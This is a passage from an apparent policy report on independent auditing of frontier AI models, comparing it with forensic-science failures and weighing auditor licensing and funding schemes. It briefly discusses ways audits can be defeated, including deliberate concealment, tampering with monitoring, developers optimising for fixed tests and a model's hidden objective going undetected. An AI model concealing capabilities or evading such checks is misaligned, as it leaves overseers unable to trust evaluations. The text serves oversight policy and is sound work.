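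Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the METR report without redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) acknowledged that the redactions make "it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that concern about competitors is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

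Byrne's distinction is sound, though MPs and their staff would struggle to check the analysis themselves. A second team of evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could instead repeat METR's calculations from the unredacted data and publish only whether they agreed.

### Must the developer pay and cooperate?

Developers can reasonably reply that someone has to pay for audits, and that it seems fairer to charge the company that creates the risk than taxpayers or charities. The company also has the models and records, and employs most of the people who understand them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic prefers to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It agrees that evaluators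 should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

The argument about access is largely right. METR could not have found the gap between the public and private reports from outside, and an auditor who treats engineers as suspects may learn less from them. Industry groups also reasonably say that AI auditing lacks the resources for mandatory audits. A regulator that assigned auditors at random today might assign some who had never evaluated a frontier model.

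A company can pay for an audit and control the evidence without choosing the auditor. Companies listed in the United States fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board but don't pick its inspectors. In Gujarat, factory owners controlled access to their plants and chimneys, but the new audit scheme required them to admit whichever auditor it sent. Illinois already requires AI developers to give their auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. A law could require the same when someone else chooses the auditor, for example through a clearinghouse of the kind some reformers propose.

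An auditor's expertise is harder to separate from the developer. An engineer can measure a chimney in a few hours, but METR needed eleven weeks at one company, building on a year of earlier reviews. If the auditor changed every year, each one would spend much of the year learning how the company works. One compromise would be to assign an auditor for three or four years, with no renewal, and not let the developer end the appointment early. She would have time to learn the company's systems and would not lose the client for writing a harsh report.

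## How wrong expert findings are discovered and corrected

An auditor who is independent of the developer can still be wrong, and someone has to discover the error. Certifying boards and courts have been bad at this. In four of the best-documented forensic failures, experts gave unreliable evidence or rulings for years with little challenge. The problems came to light through DNA tests, a gap in a logbook, missing tissue samples and a televised murder trial.

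### Hair comparison at the FBI

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They checked more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene against about 50 hairs from the suspect. If the features were consistent, the suspect could have been the source, but nobody knew how many other people had hair that looked the same. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) notes that a prominent researcher was warning by 1976 that examiners should not name one person as the source.

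In 1982 an FBI examiner, Michael Malone, told a jury in Washington, D.C., that Donald Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on a murder victim's body. Gates spent about 27 years in prison before DNA testing cleared him in 2009. By then a government task force had reviewed the work of 13 FBI laboratory examiners, including Malone. According to *Forensic Science Evidence*, scores of defendants never learned of the task force's findings.

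DNA tests also cleared two other men whom juries had convicted after hearing two other FBI hair examiners. In 2012, after the Washington Post had reported on the defendants nobody had told, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to a much larger review. They worked with the Innocence Project and the national association of criminal defence lawyers, and the four organisations settled in advance what would count as an error:

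- stating or implying that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else;
- giving odds, or calling a match rare, without valid statistics;
- citing the number of hairs the examiner had compared over the years as evidence that this match was right.

By March 2015 reviewers had read testimony from 268 trials in which an examiner had used hair to incriminate the defendant. They found errors in 257 (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or in written reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and nine of those had been executed.

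The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed more than the science supported. Many people misread it as the rate of false matches, but the hair in those trials may still have come from the defendant. A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle gives a better idea of how often matches are false. FBI examiners had used microscopes to associate 80 hairs with particular people, and DNA testing showed that nine of the hairs (11%) came from someone else.

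By 2018, reviewers had found errors by examiners in 93% of 484 trial transcripts but in only 50% of 1,729 laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. Testimony is also longer than a report, which leaves more room for mistakes, and many of the reports probably came from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Checking only the written reports would have missed many of the errors.

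### Limits on what an expert may say

The obvious remedy is to restrict how experts word their testimony. Since 2018, the Justice Department has had written rules for its examiners' testimony. For example, examiners may not claim that a method never errs.

Such rules may not be enough. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI review's standards to cases in which the convicted person was later exonerated. Of the state and local examiners who had linked a hair to the defendant, 61% had used wording that the FBI would call appropriate, such as "similar" or "consistent with". These cases show that a jury can convict an innocent person after hearing a technically correct statement. "Consistent with", for example, leaves open how many other people have such hair. The cases cannot show how often cautious wording misleads juries, because the sample contains only wrongful convictions.

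AI auditors use a similar phrase, "we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities". Requiring them to state the testers' effort and the highest plausible failure rate in the same sentence would be more useful than only banning the word "safe", which would still allow that phrase.

### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston, invented results. She joined in 2003 and soon reported several times as many drug tests as the average colleague. She identified some samples just by looking at them. When a second chemist's instrument gave a different result from hers, she sometimes added a known drug to the sample so that the next test would match. She also claimed a master's degree she did not have.

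Dookhan often testified in court, and cross-examination did not expose her. Colleagues complained in 2010, but a supervisor checked her paperwork without retesting any samples. The laboratory was not accredited, although an accreditor might also have looked mainly at paperwork. A few fake cases like those used in Houston would have been a better check, because a chemist who identifies cocaine by eye will eventually report it in a harmless white powder.

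In June 2011 staff found that 90 samples had left the evidence room with no signature in the logbook. Dookhan had taken them, and she later filled the gap with a colleague's initials. Her managers stopped her from testing drugs, but prosecutors did not hear about the problem until early 2012. The state police took over the laboratory that summer, and she confessed to them in August. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a sentence of three to five years.

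It took much longer to deal with her old cases. The state had trusted one person's records, so nobody could tell which results she had made up or which defendants were guilty. A defendant could hardly prove that his own results were false. In 2014 the state's highest court ruled that defendants whose drug certificates she had signed did not have to prove misconduct in their own cases. In January 2017 it told prosecutors to choose the convictions they could still defend and drop the rest, and that April it dismissed 21,587 cases. Many of these defendants had probably possessed drugs, and many had already served their sentences.

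### Charles Smith and the Goudge Inquiry

Charles Smith was Ontario's leading expert on suspicious deaths of children in the 1990s, though he had trained as a children's pathologist, not a forensic one. In 1991 a judge, Patrick Dunn, acquitted a 12-year-old babysitter accused of killing a toddler and criticised Smith's reasoning at length. The next year Smith became director of the province's forensic unit for children's deaths. The court had caught his error, but nobody was responsible for checking whether he had made it in other cases.

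The senior coroners who were supposed to supervise Smith had no training in forensic pathology either, and they defended him. In 1997 police charged Louise Reynolds with murdering her seven-year-old daughter after Smith concluded that someone had stabbed the girl. Other experts later concluded that a dog had caused the wounds, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2001.

The wider review began with missing tissue samples in the case of William Mullins-Johnson, who was serving a life sentence for killing his four-year-old niece. His lawyers wanted another pathologist to examine the samples, but Smith could not account for them. Staff eventually found microscope slides in his office, and outside experts who studied them saw no sign of a crime. A court acquitted Mullins-Johnson in 2007, after he had spent 12 years in prison.

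Ontario's chief coroner had meanwhile ordered a review of 45 suspicious deaths in which Smith had done the autopsy or given an opinion. Five pathologists from outside the province's system disagreed with important parts of his conclusions in 20 of them. Courts had convicted someone in 12 of those 20 cases. The government then appointed a judge, Stephen Goudge, to hold a public inquiry.

In his 2008 report, Goudge blamed Smith's supervisors as well as Smith. He recommended a professional forensic pathology service, with proper training and colleagues checking one another's work in suspicious cases. Ontario set one up in 2009. He also warned pathologists against the phrase "consistent with". Smith lost his medical licence in 2011, about ten years after he stopped doing this kind of autopsy.

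### Maryland's audit of deaths in custody

Unlike Smith, David Fowler was a certified forensic pathologist. He ran Maryland's medical examiner's office from 2003 to 2019. In 2021 he testified for the defence of Derek Chauvin, the police officer on trial for murdering George Floyd, and said he would have classified Floyd's death as "undetermined". More than 450 medical experts signed a letter asking for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure, and the state agreed.

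This review's design would suit many other fields. To choose the cases, a team of forensic doctors and social scientists started with 1,313 deaths in custody and searched the records for words associated with restraint, which left 142 (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2025). The medical examiner's office could supply complete files for 136 of these, and the team added three cases from public databases. After excluding deaths that restraint had clearly not caused, such as shootings, the team had 87.

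The state hired 12 forensic pathologists, five of them working abroad, and turned away applicants with ties to Fowler or his old office. The team removed the office's conclusions from each file, along with names and any sign of the dead person's race. Autopsy photographs, which showed skin colour, went into a second file that the pathologists could open only after giving an opinion. The team could not hide whether police had been involved, because details such as handcuffs mattered medically.

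Three reviewers separately judged each death. If they disagreed, they met to try to agree, but they did not have to. The table compares their conclusions with the original rulings.

| Manner of death | Medical examiner's office | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 48 |
| Accident | 9 | 11 |
| Natural | 7 | 1 |
| Undetermined | 59 | 14 |
| No agreement | – | 13 |

The reviewers disagreed with the office in 44 cases, including 36 deaths that they unanimously called homicides but the office had not. Here "homicide" means that another person's deliberate act led to the death, not that anyone committed a crime.

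There are good reasons not to treat the 44 cases as proven mistakes. Before any discussion, all three reviewers agreed in only 38 of the 87 cases. They agreed on 21 of the 36 disputed homicides from the start, but on the other 15 only after discussion, when a confident reviewer may have swayed the others. According to the profession's own guide, there is often no right answer. Some of the key research on the danger of holding people face down appeared after Fowler had left. The team selected restraint deaths, so the result does not apply to the office's other work.

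But the disagreement went in only one direction, whereas ordinary disagreement should go in both. The reviewers confirmed all 12 of the office's homicide rulings and added 36. Among the deaths the reviewers called homicides, the office had ruled otherwise in 86% of those involving police restraint and 46% of the rest. In nearly half of the 87 cases, the office had cited "excited delirium" or a similar state of agitation as a cause of death. The main American associations of medical examiners and emergency doctors have since rejected that diagnosis.

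Fowler did not immediately respond to The Baltimore Banner's request for comment on the findings. In 2021 he had defended the office's work and pointed out that a large team of pathologists, with several layers of supervision, had made these rulings. That is a fair point about his personal responsibility, but it makes the pattern more worrying, because the supervisors had let it continue. Maryland's attorney general said the findings did not suggest intentional misconduct by any medical examiner.

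The audit itself changed no rulings. The governor asked the attorney general to consider reopening 41 cases: the 36 disputed homicides and five more in which two of the three reviewers had chosen homicide. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025) reported that all 41 were still under review in December, that the work had no dedicated funding, and that some files were incomplete. In August 2026, the office closed the case of Mary Croker, who had died in 2010 after police restrained her, because it had too little evidence to reopen it (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review in 2010*, 2026).

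### The parts of a correction, and who is responsible for them

These corrections depended first on what people had kept. Gates needed preserved evidence for a DNA test, Mullins-Johnson needed the slides, and Maryland's reviewers needed complete files. Then someone had to disclose the problem. Dookhan's managers waited months to do so, and the first FBI task force did not inform defendants.

Outsiders also had to re-examine the work. Other pathologists did this in Ontario and Maryland, and in the FBI's hair review defence lawyers helped decide what counted as an error. The FBI never published the transcripts, the case names or its full rules for classifying statements, so other researchers cannot repeat that review.

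Finally, someone needs the power to act on the result. In the hair cases, the federal government offered free DNA tests if a court or prosecutor requested them, and promised not to raise procedural objections in federal cases. But most of the trials had taken place in state courts, and there federal officials could only report the problem and leave the response to others. In one letter about erroneous hair evidence, the Department of Justice (2013) asked the receiving office to decide what to do. The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, but Cole and colleagues found no more than 17 states that had started their own reviews, and none that had published results.

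In Texas, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a permanent body, handles much of the discovery and correction of wrong expert findings. Legislators created it in 2005 and later expanded its powers. Its nine members are seven scientists, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. It accredits crime laboratories, which must report serious problems to it, and since 2019 it has licensed their analysts. It also investigates complaints, publishes its findings, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

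The Texas commission can look beyond a single case, which a trial judge usually cannot. When problems with the FBI's hair comparisons became public, the main accreditor of American crime laboratories encouraged but did not require its members to check old cases. The commission supplied money and staff in Texas, and laboratories identified hundreds of cases for review, according to the National Institute of Justice (2015). In 2016 the commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until researchers had validated them.

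The Texas Forensic Science Commission cannot overturn a conviction, though a separate 2013 Texas law lets prisoners challenge theirs when the science has changed. Autopsies are mostly outside its authority, so it could not have disciplined someone like Smith. It is also exposed to politics because the governor appoints its members. In 2009, Governor Rick Perry replaced several of them two days before a hearing on the arson evidence against Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004.

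### What AI auditing has so far

The new state laws provide for some of these parts:

| Part | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Rules on keeping audit results | Auditor keeps reports and supporting documents for 10 years |
| Publication | Developer publishes a redacted copy | Report goes to the audited company |
| Expiry | No date, but a new audit every year | No date |
| Discipline of auditors | No body with this task | State agency can investigate and remove them |
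| Notice of a faulty method | No specific duty | Auditor updates the registry, but need not tell past clients |

Neither law clearly requires anyone to keep the audited model, which is the most important piece of evidence. California's ten-year rule covers whatever documentation is "necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results", according to the text in CalMatters. That should include test logs, but an auditor who worked through an API never had the model's weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To repeat the test, a later auditor would also need the filters, the settings and the program that marked the answers.

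Outsiders will find it hard to notice errors in reports they cannot read in full. According to LegiScan, Illinois has exempted some information connected with its law from public-records requests, so a journalist may be able to get only the redacted copy. California does not require publication. In the hair cases, defence lawyers and reporters could at least obtain trial transcripts.

Auditors should also state when a finding expires, since developers often change their models. The annual cycle in Illinois sets a rough limit of one year. Under a stricter rule, a finding would expire as soon as the developer substantially changed the model or its safeguards, but someone would have to define "substantially".

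California has gone furthest on discipline. The agency must keep every misconduct report about a registered auditor while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. These records could reveal a pattern in complaints that look minor on their own, as they might have with Smith. An audit firm may not punish employees who report misconduct or use contracts to silence them, which matters because Dookhan's colleagues were the first to suspect her. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry and can also refer the case to the state's attorney general.

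The auditor's right to fix a violation before being removed is reasonable for a missing form but makes less sense for invented test results. The law also doesn't require the agency to re-examine the auditor's earlier work after a serious violation, whereas Ontario did re-examine Smith's cases.

The largest gap concerns methods that turn out to be faulty. Suppose several audit firms use the same language model to grade answers, and in 2030 one firm discovers that the model misses 40% of the dangerous answers. An audit that reported a 3% failure rate should have reported about 5% (0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05). If the firm changed its published procedure, it would have 90 days to update its California registry entry. But the law does not require it to warn past clients, the officials who relied on its reports, or the other firms using the same model.

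A Texas crime laboratory in that position would have to tell the commission, which could then alert the other laboratories. AI auditors could correct their findings much faster than Massachusetts did, because they could run a better grader over thousands of transcripts in a few days, provided they had kept the transcripts and knew which audits had used the faulty version.

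## Whether to license AI auditors now

Texas requires its crime-laboratory analysts to hold a licence, which is stricter than a certificate because someone without a certificate may still do the work. No American state licenses AI auditors in this sense. California will require them to register, without testing them.

Some members of Congress want to go further. According to the California Assembly's privacy committee, a draft bill released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have CAISI license and discipline IVOs. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would also license IVOs. An article in Fortune (2026) supports that bill and predicts that verification would become a field of its own.

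### Build the profession now

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for starting immediately. They say that much of what matters about a model's safety is confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so publishing more documents cannot replace auditors. They also doubt that governments alone have enough technical staff or can move fast enough. Farley and Lansang (2025) likewise want mandatory audits by professionals under government oversight, which they argue could help the technology advance.

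Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor can check for herself. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Largely the company's word, plus tests of one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
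| 2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas she did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

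They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

In one example of a level 1 conclusion, the auditor reports that she tested a system for three weeks through an API and found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The reader learns how thoroughly she looked, but nobody has measured how often auditors at each level are wrong. A testing body could measure this by giving some teams level 1 access and others level 2 access to the same flawed models, then comparing how many flaws they find.

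To supply the auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality management. People without a credential could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, including graduate students, because they already have many of the skills.

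A nonprofit overseer, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the overseer's standards, but the overseer could pay its staff more than government salaries. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which is a much stronger check than reading the first auditor's file.

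Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or certify products, so they may benefit from the profession they propose. However, they want the overseer's board to include many people from outside both AI and auditing.

### Stop developers choosing their auditors

Better training would not stop a developer from hiring the most lenient qualified auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help pay for their work with fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It compares this arrangement to car safety, where buyers do not rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests.

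Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, prefer supervised private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert. One of those decisions, *Loper Bright*, ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The Gujarat trial supports neutral assignment, but its factories could not opt out. If AI developers could opt out, those with the most to hide would probably stay away, and others might leave after a harsh report. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, exposed to the political pressure its proponents want to avoid.

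Others would change only the funding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a shared fund with its own requirements for assessors, including strong internal security and a record of attacking models to find flaws. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework also suggests pooled or government funding, as well as exploring licences for evaluators.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to licensed IVOs if developers can choose among them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. This would work best for moderate, fairly common harms, because an insurer's loss in a catastrophe stops at the policy limit and insurers have little past experience to use in pricing catastrophic risk.

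### Wait for standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the state's registry because an official list can make weak auditors look respectable. Its representative warned a July 2025 hearing that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

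The Chamber and its allies were open to independent auditors but wanted them to have proper credentials, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for negligence. They said the field had almost none of this. According to the Senate's governmental organization committee, they wanted to start with voluntary outside assessments and self-assessments, and to consider mandatory audits once auditors had more experience.

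The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, would wait for international bodies such as ISO, whose AI committee had already published more than 20 standards. In the meantime, it recommends impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems. The companies it represents would face fewer outside checks under this plan, but California's accountancy regulator shared its concern, predicting inconsistent audits and overlapping oversight, according to the Senate's appropriations committee.

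The example of the American College of Forensic Examiners supports the Chamber's fear, since its official-looking approvals helped make weak credentials look sound. California will state that registration is not an endorsement, but this will help only clients who read the statement.

Waiting has drawbacks too. Firearms examiners had a professional association and a written definition of a match for decades before anyone measured their errors properly. A standards body can easily produce a document without doing any experiments. The Chamber's complaints about missing credentials and discipline are arguably reasons to license auditors properly rather than leave them alone.

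Industry is divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both California bills, while OpenAI, which was on the Alliance's 2025 membership list, supported them.

### Protect researchers whom nobody hired

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that outsiders need rules that let them take part effectively. A hired auditor mostly answers the questions in her contract, while an outsider can ask questions the company would rather avoid. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it.

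CDT also warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important ways AI causes harm and neglect the harms that affect people most. Both failures are more likely if developers set the scope of every audit.

Outsiders need legal protection as well as access. Brundage and colleagues note that a researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may lose her account for breaking the developer's terms of service, or may fear a lawsuit. They propose "safe harbors" for good-faith research. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, suggests that auditors may need to be liable for their work and that researchers may need protection from liability.

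A broad licensing law could ban unlicensed people from assessing AI at all. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 avoided this by defining an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so the definition did not cover academics or journalists working without a client.

The forensic record strongly supports scrutiny by outsiders, since journalists and defence lawyers exposed errors that certifying boards had missed. But they often needed transcripts or preserved samples to do it. An AI researcher who can only use the public product may fail, just as the team with only that access failed to find the hidden objective in the exercise. If developers give outsiders deeper access, someone will have to decide whom to trust with it, which would be a kind of credentialing.

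### Let the government inspect

Third Way, an American think tank, argues that the government should check frontier models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or independent verification organizations (IVOs) do the checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared frontier models to airplanes and wants the government to be able to block the release of models that fail their checks.

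A public inspector doesn't depend on clients for her income. She can also work with classified information about weapons, and a law could give her the power to demand evidence. New York adopted a similar arrangement in 1918 when it gave death investigation to a salaried medical examiner.

However, that office never had enough money, and neither does CAISI. Its budget is $15 million, according to Third Way, which would pay for at most 15 level 2 audits a year at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate, even if CAISI spent money on nothing else. Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's tests are not independent of industry influence, and that researchers outside both industry and the intelligence agencies should cover concerns such as privacy. Government auditors could also face pressure to favour one side, as staff in police-controlled forensic laboratories and coroners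 who were also sheriffs did despite their public salaries.

### Does a licence raise quality or just keep people out?

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations, and the results should make its supporters cautious. Stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies examined in the White House's 2015 report *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*. Blair and Chung (2019) estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

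John Barrios's study of American accountants, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), is the closest to AI auditing. State by state, the profession raised the education needed for a licence from about four years of university to five. Barrios found that the change discouraged both strong and weak candidates. On the measures he could find, such as later careers, accountants who qualified under the stricter rule were no better than those who qualified under the old one.

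Licensing has worked elsewhere. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Those laws set a minimum standard where some midwives had little training and mistakes could kill. The accountants' rule, by contrast, required an extra year of study, not necessarily in accounting, from people who were already well educated.

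A licence for AI auditors could resemble either case, depending on what applicants have to do. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 50 judge 95% of models correctly and 50 judge 80% correctly. In the 20-model proficiency test described earlier, 84% of the better group and 14% of the weaker one would pass, or 42 and 7 people. The share of better auditors would rise from 50% to 86%, but the field would lose half its applicants, including eight of the better ones. If the state instead required a degree unrelated to skill, and half of each group held it, the field would shrink just as much, but the share of better auditors would stay at 50%.

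The handwriting study suggests that this danger is real, because examiners' degrees and years of experience were not linked to their accuracy. The shortage of forensic pathologists is a reason to keep entry to AI auditing easy, but some coroners have no medical training, which is a reason to set some minimum requirement.

Existing firms may also want entry rules for their own benefit. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, supported California's registry. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier under an earlier version of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Both may be right about the public interest, but legislators should not leave writing the exam to such firms. A shortage of licensed auditors could also make audits very expensive, which Desai says would shut out smaller AI developers.

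### Can one credential cover the whole job?

An audit might cover a bioweapons test, protection against theft of the model's weights, and compliance with Illinois law, and few people could judge all three. Under the plan from Brundage and colleagues, specialists would hold separate endorsements and a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit.

The Chamber raised the same difficulty in opposing an early version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-person commission to set standards. It said no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law gives the work to a state agency advised by working groups.

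Forensic experience mostly favours narrow credentials, since Steven Hayne and Charles Smith were both trained pathologists who lacked proper forensic qualifications.

Specialists can each be competent and still disagree, as doctors and engineers did over shaken baby syndrome, and someone has to combine their findings. Very narrow credentials are also hard to administer. If only 30 people in the country qualify in AI biosecurity, nearly all of them will have trained or worked with one another, and the certifier will struggle to find an impartial examiner.

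### Can standards keep up with the models?

The international standard for bodies that certify people went 14 years between its last two editions, while AI developers release new models every few months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. They warn that companies will optimise for any fixed test, but also that very flexible rules let a developer shop for a favourable opinion. The NTIA advises auditors to show their work where no agreed standard exists, so that others can evaluate it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405.

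Both sides could cite the early rules for DNA evidence. The ceiling principle was a poor official standard, which supports waiting, but the National Research Council dropped it within four years, which suggests that a poor early standard can be corrected.

A first standard for AI auditors could cover practices that will not change with the next model, such as keeping transcripts, reporting how long the testers tried, and measuring the grader's errors. Auditors could then replace the test questions as often as needed.

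### How much will AI do itself?

AI agents already search models for hidden flaws, and language models grade the results. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost of audits, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. People are still better at some parts of auditing, such as designing new evaluations.

A licensing exam written today might test skills that auditors no longer need in two years. By then, the human auditor may mainly choose the questions, check how often her AI agents are wrong, and take responsibility for the report. In that case, validating the agents would matter more than licensing the auditor.

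Courts have met a similar change with DNA software. The software's accuracy on some DNA mixtures supports validating the tool first. But the trouble with New York City's program showed that laboratories also need people who understand the tool well enough to question it. AI auditing is more complicated because an auditor's agent may run on a model made by the company she is auditing or by its competitor, and may share the blind spots of the model it is examining.

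Automation could weaken the economic case against licensing. If each auditor can do ten times as much work, a rule that keeps out a quarter of them will do less harm.

### A staged option

One cautious plan would tighten the rules only as evidence accumulated:

| Stage | What auditors would have to do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and disclosure | Publish their methods, conflicts of interest and known error rates, and keep their records | Several rounds of proficiency tests that reliably distinguish good auditors from poor ones |
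| Specialty certificates | Pass a practical test to use the title, though others could still do audits | Fewer errors by certified auditors in blind tests, and enough of them to do the required work |
| Exclusive licences | Hold a licence to sign an audit required by law | Regular review, with the licence rule lapsing unless legislators renew it |

The licence would cover only the signing of required audits, so academics and journalists could keep testing models without one. Even the first stage costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5–10 million a year.

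The second stage of this plan will never begin if nobody pays for the proficiency tests. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, probably before any such test exists, so the people who sign them would be registered at most.

The most serious objection is that voluntary stages tend to become permanent. American courts can still hear testimony from toxicologists who lack the certificate their profession introduced in the 1970s, and Britain's forensic regulator waited 14 years for legal powers. By the time there are good tests of AI auditors, the auditing firms that do badly on them may have large clients and lobbyists. Brundage and colleagues think customers, investors and insurers can press auditors to meet standards for a while, but that this pressure will eventually reach its limits.

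Workplace drug testing moved much faster, probably because the laboratories had a narrow job. Mandatory guidelines came about three years after the CDC's alarming results. A legislature could also move early on the narrowest parts of AI auditing. For example, it could license firms to check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, long before it licensed anyone to judge whether a model was safe.

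For the rest, legislators could set a date, say 2031, after which only certified auditors could sign a required audit. The responsible agency could postpone the date by publishing evidence that the tests were not ready. The agency might still approve a poor test to meet the date, and a bad licence would be hard to abolish once people had paid to earn it.
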